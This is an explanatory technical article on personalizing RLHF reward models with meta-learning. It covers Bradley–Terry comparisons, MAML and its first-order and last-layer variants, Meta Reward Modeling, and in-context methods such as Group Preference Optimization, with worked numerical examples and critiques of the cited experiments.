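# Meta-learning reward models that adapt to new users from a few comparisons

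## What it means to adapt a reward model to a new user

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score, the reward, to a response to a prompt. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the reward model to give higher rewards to the responses people prefer, then train a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. The reward model replaces human judges because nobody can read all the responses a chatbot produces in training. Usually all users share one reward model, but personalized reward models give the same response different rewards for different users. Some can adapt to a new user from a handful of that person's choices, because training across many users has prepared them to do so. This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

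### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid annotators a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict the annotators' choices.

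To get from scores to choices they needed an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone in the field makes the same one. It is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whichever response the person chooses. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one gives a loss roughly equal to the difference between the two rewards.

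The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. A reward of 50 therefore means nothing on its own, and one user's 50 can't be meaningfully compared with another's.

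### When users disagree

The function r(x, y) takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but no information about the user. Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of users, one that likes detailed answers and one that likes concise ones. If the groups are equal in size and we fit a single shared reward model to everyone's comparisons, the loss is lowest when the two answers get the same reward. The model then predicts a 50% chance that any given user will prefer the detailed answer, even though every user has a clear preference.

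If 80% of users prefer the detailed answer, the model fits best when it scores that answer log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other, which gives a predicted preference of 80%. This prediction is accurate for the population as a whole, but the model always ranks the wrong answer first for the other 20% of users, and more data of the same kind won't help them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of the average probability that people in the population prefer a response to the alternatives. At the minimum of the loss, the sum of the probabilities that the population picks a response over each rival increases with that response's reward, so responses that people pick more often on average must have higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited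 data, pairs drawn at random and a reward function that can take any shape (with a penalty on large rewards), so a real network will only approximate the result.

A Borda count reflects how many people prefer something, but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. To use invented numbers, if the omission benefits each of 80 richer students by 1 unit and harms each of 20 poorer students by 10, it does 120 units of net harm. The pooled reward model still scores the omission higher because 80 of the 100 students prefer it.

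### A newcomer with three choices

Users rarely provide enough comparisons to fit a separate reward model to each user's data alone. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), paid volunteers took 70 minutes on average to complete a survey and about six rated conversations. Ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to spend that long without pay.

A reward model has far more parameters than a few comparisons can determine. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each prompt and response with 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model, so even the simplest personal model, a weighted sum of those numbers, has 4,096 weights. Some setting of those weights will fit practically any three choices perfectly, including the exact opposite of the ones the user made, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the user. *One Adapts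 to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this overfitting as one half of the field's dilemma. The other half is that a shared model misses individual preferences.

Shrinking the model helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. Take an invented case small enough to check by hand. There are two base reward functions, that is, reward functions common to all users, which each user weights differently. One scores a response on thoroughness and the other on warmth, and a user's reward is

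r = w₁ × thoroughness + w₂ × warmth.

Earlier users mostly wanted thorough answers, so the model starts everyone at the weights (1, 0) for thoroughness and warmth. A new user then makes three choices between pairs of responses. Because only differences in reward matter, each choice can be described by two numbers, how much more thorough and how much warmer the chosen response was than the rejected one.

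| Choice | Thoroughness, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected | Reward difference at (1, 0) | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |

A negative reward difference means that the model ranks the rejected response first, so the starting weights mispredict the first two choices. They predict the third correctly only because the warmer response was also more thorough. The total loss is 2.76. Giving each response a probability of one half would have produced a loss of 2.08, so for this person, predictions based on earlier users' preferences are worse than predictions based on no information.

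The weights (0, 1), (0.4, 1) and (−1, 1) all predict the newcomer's three choices correctly, but they describe different people: one who doesn't care about thoroughness, one who likes it somewhat, and one who dislikes it. The three comparisons aren't enough to determine which weights are right, and the difference affects later predictions. If one response is one unit more thorough and half a unit warmer than its rival, the first two sets of weights predict that the newcomer will choose it, while (−1, 1) predicts that they won't.

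Minimizing the loss also provides no stopping point. The total loss over the three choices is 1.10 at (0, 1) and less than 0.01 at (0, 10), and going further always lowers it. Without a constraint, the fitted model ends up more than 99% confident in every prediction after only three choices. To do better, it needs information about what people tend to be like and how much to adjust to a few choices, which it can only get from other users.

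### Each user as a task

Meta-learning treats fitting a reward model to one user as a single training example. Cai and colleagues treat each user i as a task and split that user's comparisons into two sets that don't overlap. They adapt the model to the few comparisons in the support set Sᵢ, then score it on those in the query set Qᵢ.

Write θ for everything that training sets, and A(θ, Sᵢ) for the reward function that comes out when a model with parameters θ adapts to the support set Sᵢ. Meta-training looks for the θ that minimizes

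Σᵢ L( A(θ, Sᵢ), Qᵢ ),

where the sum runs over the training users and L is the Bradley–Terry loss. A shared reward model minimizes Σᵢ L( r, Sᵢ ∪ Qᵢ ) with the same r for everyone. The difference is that meta-training computes the loss after adaptation. It doesn't matter whether the unadapted model suits anybody, provided that a few comparisons from a user are enough to put it right.

Each round of training therefore has an inner step, which adapts the model to some users' support sets, and an outer step, which changes θ so that the adapted models would have done better on the query sets. The two sets must not overlap, because otherwise a model could do well on the query set by memorizing the support set. Cai and colleagues put only 10% of each training user's comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set, so the inner step has to work from little data during training, as it does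 with new users.

By the definition above, Bose and colleagues' method is few-shot adaptation without meta-training. It also uses weighted base reward functions, but it fits them and the training users' weights together on all the training comparisons. For a new user, it freezes the base functions and fits a new set of weights from a few comparisons. The training loss never measures how well the model would adapt from so few comparisons. Whether meta-training improves on this simpler method is an empirical question.

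Recommender systems also have to serve new users with no history, and they have long done so by drawing on data from other users. Bose and colleagues start from this approach, which uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is blank, and the method fills the blanks by assuming that every row is a mixture of a few basic patterns. A film service can build such a table because its catalogue is finite. For a reward model, the items are prompts paired with responses, and there are too many possible texts to list, so the basic patterns have to be functions that can score a text nobody has written yet.

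In either field, the method depends on new users being somewhat like earlier ones. If the person who made the three choices in the example had tastes that no combination of thoroughness and warmth could express, setting w₁ and w₂ more skillfully would not help.

The methods differ mainly in A, the adaptation step. Cai and colleagues start the user's weights at a learned point and update them with one or a few gradient steps. In-context methods put the support set in the model's input as text and leave all the weights unchanged. Poddar and colleagues use an encoder, a network that turns the support set into a vector (the latent code) in one forward pass, and give that vector to the reward model as an additional input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores the choices in fast weights, a small set of model weights updated for each user at test time.

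### Unseen users and new prompts

"Generalization" can mean two things here, and papers don't always distinguish them. A model may have to predict what a known user will choose on a new prompt, or it may have to predict the choices of an unseen user, someone who was absent from meta-training and supplies a support set afterwards. Cai and colleagues define unseen users in essentially this way in a footnote. Unseen users in this sense still provide some choices for the model to adapt to, whereas a person who has made none gets the starting weights.

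A model can pass the first test without inferring the user's taste from a few comparisons, because it may have already stored that taste in its parameters during training, perhaps from hundreds of the user's comparisons. Good predictions on a new prompt then show that the taste carries over to new topics, which is useful, but only a test on unseen users can show whether the model can infer a taste from four comparisons.

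Bose and colleagues measure accuracy separately for seen and unseen users. They split each user's comparisons into a part for fitting and a part for testing. The seen users' fitting data train the base reward functions, and the unseen users' fitting data are the support sets. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, regardless of the margin, so guessing gives 50%.

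### Four data sets

Much of the evidence comes from four data sets. Two record the choices of real people, and two use simulated users, in which a rule or a model produces the preference labels instead of a person.

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM data set by recruiting 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Later researchers turn these ratings into comparisons. Cai and colleagues drop everyone with fewer than six dialogues, which leaves 1,287 users with about six each. Bose and colleagues use the same cut-off and report an average of seven, though Kirk and colleagues asked participants to complete six. Of the four data sets, PRISM comes closest to what a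 real newcomer would provide. Kirk and colleagues encouraged people to raise matters of values and controversy, so the data should contain plenty of disagreement. But because participants chose their own prompts, two of them will hardly ever have judged the same pair of answers, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep to 50 words, so someone who loves thorough answers had little chance to show it.

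The Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset contains the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. After Cai and colleagues remove annotators with fewer than 50 labels, 40 remain, with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. This is far more data per person than PRISM offers, so researchers have to withhold most of it to simulate a new user. Cai and colleagues allow 50 pairs for each unseen user. It is unclear how well the labels reflect the annotators' personal tastes. Stiennon and colleagues wanted annotators to judge summaries as the researchers would, by how faithfully they conveyed the post. They trained the annotators with detailed instructions and regular feedback, and annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This training was good practice for building a shared reward model, but it probably removed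 much of the variation that a personalized one is meant to learn.

UF-P is built from *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5 on several aspects of quality, so it contains no human choices. Poddar and colleagues turned each of these aspects into a user who always prefers the answer rated higher on it. UF-P-2 has one user for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 adds one for instruction following and one for truthfulness. They then removed the pairs on which all users agree or are undecided. In UF-P-2, the two users therefore disagree on every remaining pair, so a shared reward model is bound to score about 50%, and any method that can tell the users apart will look impressive by comparison. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the test prompts are new but the two or four user types are the same as in training, so UF-P has no unseen users.

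*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) has 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, all from strong models, so that choosing between them is more a matter of taste than of quality. Ten existing reward models score every answer, and a simulated user is a set of ten weights on those scores. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. Its single parameter controls how varied the users are. At very small values, each user follows one of the ten reward models almost exactly, and at large values, all users converge on the same blend. Researchers can easily generate as many users as an experiment needs. Bose and colleagues generate 1,000 for training and another 1,000 as unseen users, whereas Wang and colleagues train on 100, add 20 unseen users for the test, and report one accuracy for both groups together.

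Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. Each PersonalLLM user is by construction a weighted sum of a few common reward functions. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues build the same form into their models, so results on the data set may overstate how well such methods work. Its unseen users are also drawn from the same distribution as the training users, and real new users may not be.

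## Learning a starting point that a few gradient steps can adapt

The newcomer in the example began at the weights (1, 0) because earlier users mostly wanted thorough answers. Those weights suit a typical earlier user but may not be easy to correct for others. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead chooses the starting point by how well the model predicts after a gradient step or two on a particular user's data. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image recognition, curve fitting and simulated robots. "Model-agnostic" means that it works for any model that gradient descent can train, including reward models.

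### The inner step

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. MAML's inner step does this using only one user's support set S. Starting from parameters θ, it moves to

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_S(θ).

Here L_S is the Bradley–Terry loss on the support set, ∇L_S is its gradient (its slope with respect to each parameter), and α is the step size.

When the reward is a weighted sum, as in the example, the step is easy to work out by hand. Each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. The strength of the pull is one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, so it is greatest for the choices the model gave the lowest probability. With the loss summed over the newcomer's three choices and a step size of 1, the pulls are as follows.

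| Choice | Predicted chance before | Strength of pull | Change in thoroughness weight | Change in warmth weight | Predicted chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.73 | −0.73 | +0.37 | 63% |
| 2 | 38% | 0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 | 78% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.38 | +0.19 | +0.38 | 81% |
| Total | | | −0.85 | +1.37 | |

The weights move from (1, 0) to about (0.15, 1.37), and the loss on the three choices falls from 2.76 to 0.92. Fitting those three choices is little evidence that the model can predict others, so suppose the newcomer makes a fourth choice that wasn't used for adaptation, picking a response that is one unit less thorough and 0.3 units warmer than its rival. The predicted probability of this choice is 0.27 under the starting weights and 0.57 under the adapted weights.

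The three choices were consistent with a person who somewhat likes thoroughness and with one who dislikes it. Starting from (1, 0), the step ends at a slightly positive weight on thoroughness. Starting from (0, 0), the same choices and step size would have led to (−0.5, 1.25), which describes someone who dislikes thoroughness. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting point, which acts as a prior belief about what people are like.

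Taking only one step also limits overconfidence: the adapted model is at most 81% confident in any of the three choices.

### The outer step

The outer step updates θ, the parameters before adaptation, to reduce the query losses of a batch of training users. This requires the gradient of each query loss L_Q with respect to θ, although L_Q is computed using θ′, the parameters after adaptation.

To connect the two, imagine shifting the starting point by a tiny amount δ. The first term in the formula for θ′ shifts by δ. The second term shifts too, because the slope of the support loss is different at the new starting point. The slope changes by Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the support loss, a table of its second derivatives. So θ′ shifts by (I − αH)δ, where I is the identity matrix, and the chain rule gives

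∇_θ L_Q(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇L_Q(θ′).

The gradient on the right is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters. The factor in front of it accounts for how moving the starting point changes the inner step.

The newcomer in the example can serve as a training user whose query set is the fourth choice. Raising the starting warmth weight by 0.1 raises the adapted warmth weight by only about 0.05, because a model that starts with a higher warmth weight predicts the three choices better, so the inner step raises that weight less. The query gradient at the adapted weights is (0.43, −0.13), and multiplying by I − αH turns it into (0.29, −0.02). An outer step of size 1 therefore moves the starting weights from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.02). This lowers the thoroughness weight but barely changes the warmth weight, since adapting to the user's own choices supplies most of the warmth.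 After the same inner step from the new starting point, the model predicts the fourth choice with probability 0.61, up from 0.57.

In real training, the outer step sums such gradients over many users, and some of these users prefer thorough answers, so their gradients push the parameters the other way. The learned starting point is a compromise among these users, which a few gradient steps then adapt to each one.

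Finn and colleagues used sine waves to show how much the starting point can matter. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and a small network had to reproduce it from a few points. They compared MAML with ordinary pretraining, in which one network trains on all the waves together and then takes gradient steps on points from a new wave. Different waves give different outputs for the same input, so pretraining teaches the network to output their average. A shared reward model has the same problem when users disagree. Given five points from a new wave, the pretrained network had a mean squared error of 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten, compared with 0.67 and 0.35 for the MAML network. The MAML network could also continue the curve into the other half of the range when all the points came from one half. The waves are an easy case because they all share an exact form that five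 points nearly determine, whereas tastes in chatbot answers may have no such form.

### First-order variants

Applying the factor I − αH requires an additional backward pass through the network, which multiplies the Hessian by a vector without computing the whole matrix. If adaptation takes several inner steps, each contributes its own factor.

First-order variants leave the factor out. They run the inner step and compute the query gradient at the adapted parameters, but apply that gradient to the starting point as though the inner step had only shifted it by a constant. Finn and colleagues found almost no loss in accuracy from this shortcut on MiniImagenet, a benchmark in which a model must tell apart five kinds of object from one or five pictures of each. With one picture per kind, accuracy was 48.1% for the first-order version and 48.7% for the full one. With five, it was 63.2% and 63.1%,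 respectively. Dropping the factor sped up the network computation by roughly 33%.

They suggest that the second derivatives may be close to zero in most places, because networks of the usual type are nearly linear over short distances. This explanation is incomplete for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is curved even when the reward is exactly linear in the weights, and it is most curved where the predicted preference is closest to 50/50. In the invented example, leaving out the factor makes the outer gradient more than 50% longer and turns it by about 13 degrees. But the example uses a very large step size, and the correction is proportional to the step size α, so it would be negligible here at α = 0.001.

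### Adapting only the last layer

The original MAML changes every parameter in the inner step. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is necessary. A network's earlier layers turn an input into features, and its last layer weights those features to produce an output. The researchers trained models with MAML on MiniImageNet, then let the inner step change only the last layer at test time. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When they let the whole network adapt, the features hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between outputs before and after adaptation was above 0.9 for the earlier layers and below 0.5 for the last layer.

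They concluded that MAML mostly works by learning features that every task can reuse. Their simplified algorithm, ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), adapts only the last layer in both training and testing. Its accuracy on MiniImageNet was 46.7% with one picture and 61.5% with five, against MAML's 46.9% and 63.1%. On Omniglot, a benchmark of handwritten characters, ANIL did better than MAML. Its iterations ran on average 1.7 times as fast as MAML's in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time.

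This may not carry over directly to preferences. In the image tasks, the last layer has to change because each new task assigns different objects to the same outputs. A reward model has one output that means the same thing for everyone, so that reason doesn't apply. The case for adapting only its last layer is that if the earlier layers already measure thoroughness, warmth and whatever else people care about, users differ only in how they weight these qualities, and the last layer holds those weights.

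Reweighting existing features can't create missing ones. BOIL does the opposite of ANIL by keeping the output layer fixed and forcing the features to change. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different domain than the training tasks. Reusing features therefore seems likely to work better for users who resemble earlier ones than for users who don't.

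### Robot tasks before users

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) was an early application of MAML to preferences. Its goal was to let people teach a robot by comparing short clips of its movements. Each task, such as closing a window or opening a drawer, had its own reward function, and Hejna and Sadigh did not model differences between people. The reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the sums for two clips to calculate the probability that a person chooses one over the other.

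Meta-training on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, used ten kinds of task with 25 variations each. Every variation had 6,000 comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million. The simulator provides each task's true reward, which determined the better clip in each comparison, so no human labelling was needed. Training used support and query sets of 32 comparisons and learned the inner step size along with the starting point.

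On a new task, comparisons arrive in batches while the robot practises. After each batch, Hejna and Sadigh discard the adapted reward model, return to the meta-learned starting point, and adapt again to all the comparisons gathered so far. A version that began at the same starting point but kept training the same model after each batch did worse, though generally still better than PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch.

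They tested six unseen tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE's developers had used. On five of the six, the robot performed as well as one trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same reduced budget. The claim that meta-learning needs about 20 times less feedback comes from this result. But the budgets still ranged from 200 comparisons for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into place, far more than a chatbot user will provide. The 20-fold figure also counts only comparisons on the new task, not the 1.5 million used in meta-training, which a simulator supplied for free. Nobody has a simulator that can do this for the real preferences of each chatbot user, so meta-training across users requires either collecting comparisons from real people or settling for simulated users.

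The tests with real people were small. One expert user trained four simulated tasks with between 36 and 100 comparisons each, counting those the user skipped. In another test, four users, all familiar with the field, each gave 48 comparisons for a robot arm that had to reach an unknown target, and meta-learning beat PEBBLE for all four. Performance began to decline when a user's choices matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. In theory, the clips on which the reward models disagreed most should have been the most informative to compare, but they often looked identical to people.

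Hejna and Sadigh expected training from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is far from the training tasks. The meta-learned starting point was a mild hindrance in their door-closing task. The robot arm can close the door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made real progress on this task. The meta-learned starting point came from tasks that involve handling objects, so it was biased towards grasping the handle first.

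They also mention users' differing styles as a source of inconsistent labels, and leave that problem to later work. Personalized reward modelling aims to learn these differences.

### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues apply MAML to chatbot users in a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. User i's reward for response y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = w_{i,1} φ₁(x, y) + … + w_{i,K} φ_K(x, y),

where φ₁ to φ_K are the base reward functions and the w's are the user's weights. The invented example has the same form, with thoroughness and warmth as its two base functions. Here, though, training must find the base functions, and nothing guarantees that they match any quality with a name. They take as input a list of numbers that Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, computes for each prompt and response. Skywork-Reward itself stays fixed.

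Each round of meta-training goes through these steps:

1. Draw two training users and make the 10/90 split into support and query sets for each.
2. Give each user a copy of the starting weights w₀, and take one gradient step on the support set. This inner step changes only the user's weights and leaves the base functions alone.
3. Compute each user's Bradley–Terry loss on the query set with the adapted weights.
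4. Change both w₀ and the base functions so as to reduce the query losses, with more emphasis on users whose losses are high.

In one Reddit TL;DR setting, each user has 100 training comparisons. The model adapts to 10 of them, then predicts the other 90. For an unseen user, it runs the inner step on whatever comparisons the user supplies and stores the resulting weights.

The base functions affect the query loss in two ways. They score the responses in the query set, and they affect the inner step, because the gradient on the support set depends on their scores for the responses there. The full outer gradient includes both effects, so it pushes the base functions to predict well once weighted and to make the right weights learnable from a few choices. A first-order version would include only the first effect.

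The design closely resembles ANIL, with the base functions as the earlier layers and the user's weights as the last one. Cai and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original MAML, a single network whose parameters are all updated in both loops. It reached 63.8% accuracy on unseen users, compared with 64.9% for the full method, so letting the inner step change more parameters made the predictions worse here.

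### What meta-learning contributes

Cai and colleagues measured the contribution of meta-learning by removing it and training each user's weights independently. On unseen users, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the largest drop from removing any single component. These figures are averages over 20 random divisions of the users, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the 1.8-point gap is unlikely to come from how the users happened to be divided.

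This is the paper's best direct evidence that meta-training beats the simpler approach of learning base functions and then fitting a new user's weights. I find it fairly convincing, though limited.

Part of the 1.8-point gain may come from the emphasis on high-loss users, which happens in the outer loop and so is presumably removed along with meta-learning. The full method without this emphasis scored 64.5%, which would leave about 1.4 points for meta-learning itself. Seen users gained almost as much as unseen ones (64.8% against 63.1% without meta-learning), so the benefit isn't specific to new users. The variant without meta-learning also did about a point worse than a shared reward model, so more than half of the 1.8 points only offsets that deficit.

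It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the user. Both loops use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. On its first step, a fresh Adam optimizer moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, however steep the slope, so only the slope's sign matters. The page for the released PRISM model, Cai and colleagues' *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (2026), gives an evaluation command with one inner step at a learning rate of 0.001. If that evaluation creates a fresh optimizer for each user, as the example in Cai and colleagues' code does, then each of the user's two weights goes up or down by about 0.001. Every user ends up with one of just four reward functions. (The code example takes five steps, which allows more variety but still moves each weight by only about 0.005.)

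The effect of so small a move depends on the size of the starting weights. A change of 0.001 can greatly alter a user's rankings if the weights are near zero, but if they are near 1 it can reverse only near-ties, and most of the benefit of meta-training must then come from better base functions shared by all users. Scoring unseen users with the starting weights, before any adaptation, would distinguish these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include this variant. Accuracy rises as unseen users supply more comparisons, which is indirect evidence that the inner step has some effect.

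### Whether two weights are enough

Cai and colleagues use two base functions, which seems very few for the variety of human taste. The limit is even tighter for ranking responses, because doubling both of a user's weights makes the model's predictions more confident but never changes which response it ranks first. Only the direction of the weights affects the ranking, so each user's rankings are determined by a single number, the angle of the weights.

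Finn and colleagues found that adaptation can fail when the inner step changes only a vector of extra inputs and leaves the network's own parameters fixed. This restricted version worked about as well as MAML for moving a point to a target in two dimensions. But it failed to make a simulated cheetah run forwards or backwards as required, with a return of −42.5 after three steps, compared with 315.7 for MAML.

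But when Cai and colleagues varied the number of base functions, performance improved slightly from one to two and not noticeably beyond that. If having only two weights limited the model's performance, adding a third or a tenth should have helped.

This is a weaker answer to the objection than it appears. With one base function, a user's single weight can only scale the reward or, if the weight is negative, reverse it. Unless the weight is negative, all users get the same ranking, so the model is in effect a shared one. The slight gain from one base function to two is therefore a rough measure of how much letting users differ helps in these experiments. Perhaps the participants' choices contain little stable personal taste. Perhaps Skywork-Reward's numbers, which come from a model of general quality, leave out what distinguishes one user from another. Or the choices may reflect personal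 taste, but a few comparisons and one short step can't recover it. In any of these cases, extra base functions wouldn't help even if people's tastes were rich.

PersonalLLM would be a good test, because its simulated users weight ten known reward models. If two weights are too few, accuracy on it should keep rising as the number of base functions grows. Cai and colleagues evaluated their method only on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR.

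### The cost of meta-training

Meta-training takes more computation than ordinary training because every outer step contains an inner step for each user in the batch, and the full gradient must pass back through it. Cai and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, though they keep the extra computation small. Skywork-Reward can process each response once, before training starts. The inner step changes only the user's two weights, so the Hessian for them is a two-by-two matrix. In the released code, the base functions map 4,096 numbers to two, using about 8,200 trainable weights in all.

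The developer runs meta-training once. After that, adapting to a new user takes a gradient step on two weights and the space to store them. If the inner step instead changed every weight in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the developer would have to store 8 billion numbers per user, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Cai and colleagues leave meta-learning of the full model to future work, provided training stays stable and does not require too much compute.

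Storing only a user's two weights makes the system harder to update. The weights work only with the base functions they were fitted with, so if a new round of meta-training changes those functions, the developer has to repeat the inner step for each user. That step needs the user's comparisons, which the developer must either have kept or collect again.

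## Giving the model the user's past choices as context

In-context methods store a user's comparisons without fitting any weights to them. Each time the model scores a response, its input contains these comparisons (the support set), followed by the new prompt and response. The developer can update the user's information by adding comparisons to the input or leaving some out. The developer can also reuse the comparisons with a new model, unlike the weights that Cai and colleagues store.

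In the notation of meta-training, the adapted reward function A(θ, S) is now r(x, y | S). A fixed network can still give different users different rewards because of attention, the operation a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) uses to combine information from different parts of its input. At each position, attention compares the content there with the content at other positions and takes the most information from the positions that match best.

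The newcomer's three choices show how this can do the work of training. Suppose a simplified attention layer scores a new response by its similarity to each past response. It adds the similarity if the user chose the past response and subtracts it if the user rejected it. Let the similarity of two responses be the product of their thoroughness scores plus the product of their warmth scores. Over the three comparisons, the new response then gets a reward of

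−1 × thoroughness + 2.5 × warmth.

One gradient step from the weights (0, 0) gave (−0.5, 1.25), which is half as much on each quality, so the two methods rank all responses in the same order. But a transformer's design doesn't make it compute this sum, so it has to learn to compute it or something equally useful.

### Prompting an untrained model

The simplest in-context method is to put examples in the prompt of an ordinary language model. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tried this on opinion surveys. They gave two language models 15 or 20 examples of how a demographic group had answered survey questions, then asked them to predict the group's answers to a new question. The models' predictions were worse with the examples than without them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompt's format was too different from the text the models had been trained on.

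They then fine-tuned the same models on prompts of this kind from many groups. Each prompt gave some of a group's answers as context, and the model learned to predict the group's answer to another question. Fine-tuning greatly improved predictions for groups that were not in the training data, and it was the second-best method they tested on the US survey.

An ordinary language model and a meta-trained one receive much the same prompts, but they are trained differently. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word, and for most text, being able to infer a stranger's opinions from 15 labelled examples helps little with that. Meta-training computes its loss on the query set, so it trains the model to use the support set in ways that improve its query predictions.

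### Group Preference Optimization

The best method in these experiments was Group Preference Optimization (GPO). It adds a small, separate transformer to the language model, which itself stays fixed. GPO makes a prediction in these steps:

1. The language model turns each survey question, together with one possible answer, into an embedding (a vector that represents the text). GPO uses the average of the model's vectors for all the words.
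2. For questions in the support set, GPO attaches the share of the group that picked the answer. For new questions, it attaches a zero.
3. The small transformer attends over the support set and predicts the missing shares.

In each training round, GPO draws a group, randomly picks 10 to 100 of its examples as a support set, and predicts the group's remaining answers. Varying the size of this set prepares GPO for new groups that supply few examples or many.

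Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 US demographic groups with 500 survey questions and on 14 countries with 2,554 questions. For groups absent from training, its predictions scored on average 7.1% higher than the fine-tuned language model's on the US survey and 8.4% higher than the second-best method's on the international survey. The fine-tuned language model also took about 4.7 times as long to train.

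These margins don't measure adaptation alone. All groups answered the same questions, so GPO had probably seen in training how other groups answered the questions it had to predict for a new one. Simply predicting the training groups' average answer, the equivalent of using a shared reward model, might have done well too, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include that baseline. GPO's predictions for Nigeria did improve when it was given fewer than ten examples as context, which is some evidence of real adaptation.

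GPO also predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the other methods across 15 surveys, each on a different topic. For each survey, Zhao and colleagues took 100 respondents with 30 answers each, and used 12 of each respondent's answers to predict the other 18.

Adding a description of the group to the input made GPO slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small transformer lacks the general knowledge needed to use it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what Hindus or college graduates tend to think, but GPO is trained only on embeddings and percentages from a few groups.

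Survey answers are also much simpler than chatbot responses. Zhao and colleagues describe how GPO could learn from comparisons, by taking two responses per example and predicting which one the user prefers, but they didn't test this. To rank ten candidate responses, this version would have to compare all 45 pairs. When Wang and colleagues later applied GPO to pairs of chatbot responses, it did about as well as a shared reward model or worse.

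### The order and length of the history

A standard transformer encodes the position of each input token, so shuffling a user's past choices can change the reward it predicts, even though the evidence is the same. A gradient step gives the same result in any order because it sums the gradients from all the comparisons.

GPO avoids this by leaving out the position labels. Without them the transformer couldn't tell which score belongs to which answer, so GPO joins each answer and its score into a single input. It also prevents the new answers from attending to one another. GPO scored 0.80 to 0.82, depending on the number of training groups, while a standard transformer scored 0.77 to 0.78. A score of 1 would be a perfect match with the group's answers. The two designs also differ in other ways, so their treatment of order may explain only part of the gap.

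A language model that takes comparisons as text needs its position labels, because word order matters within each response. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) draws a new subset of a user's choices each time that user comes up in training. This should make the model less dependent on any particular selection, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer when the choices are reordered.

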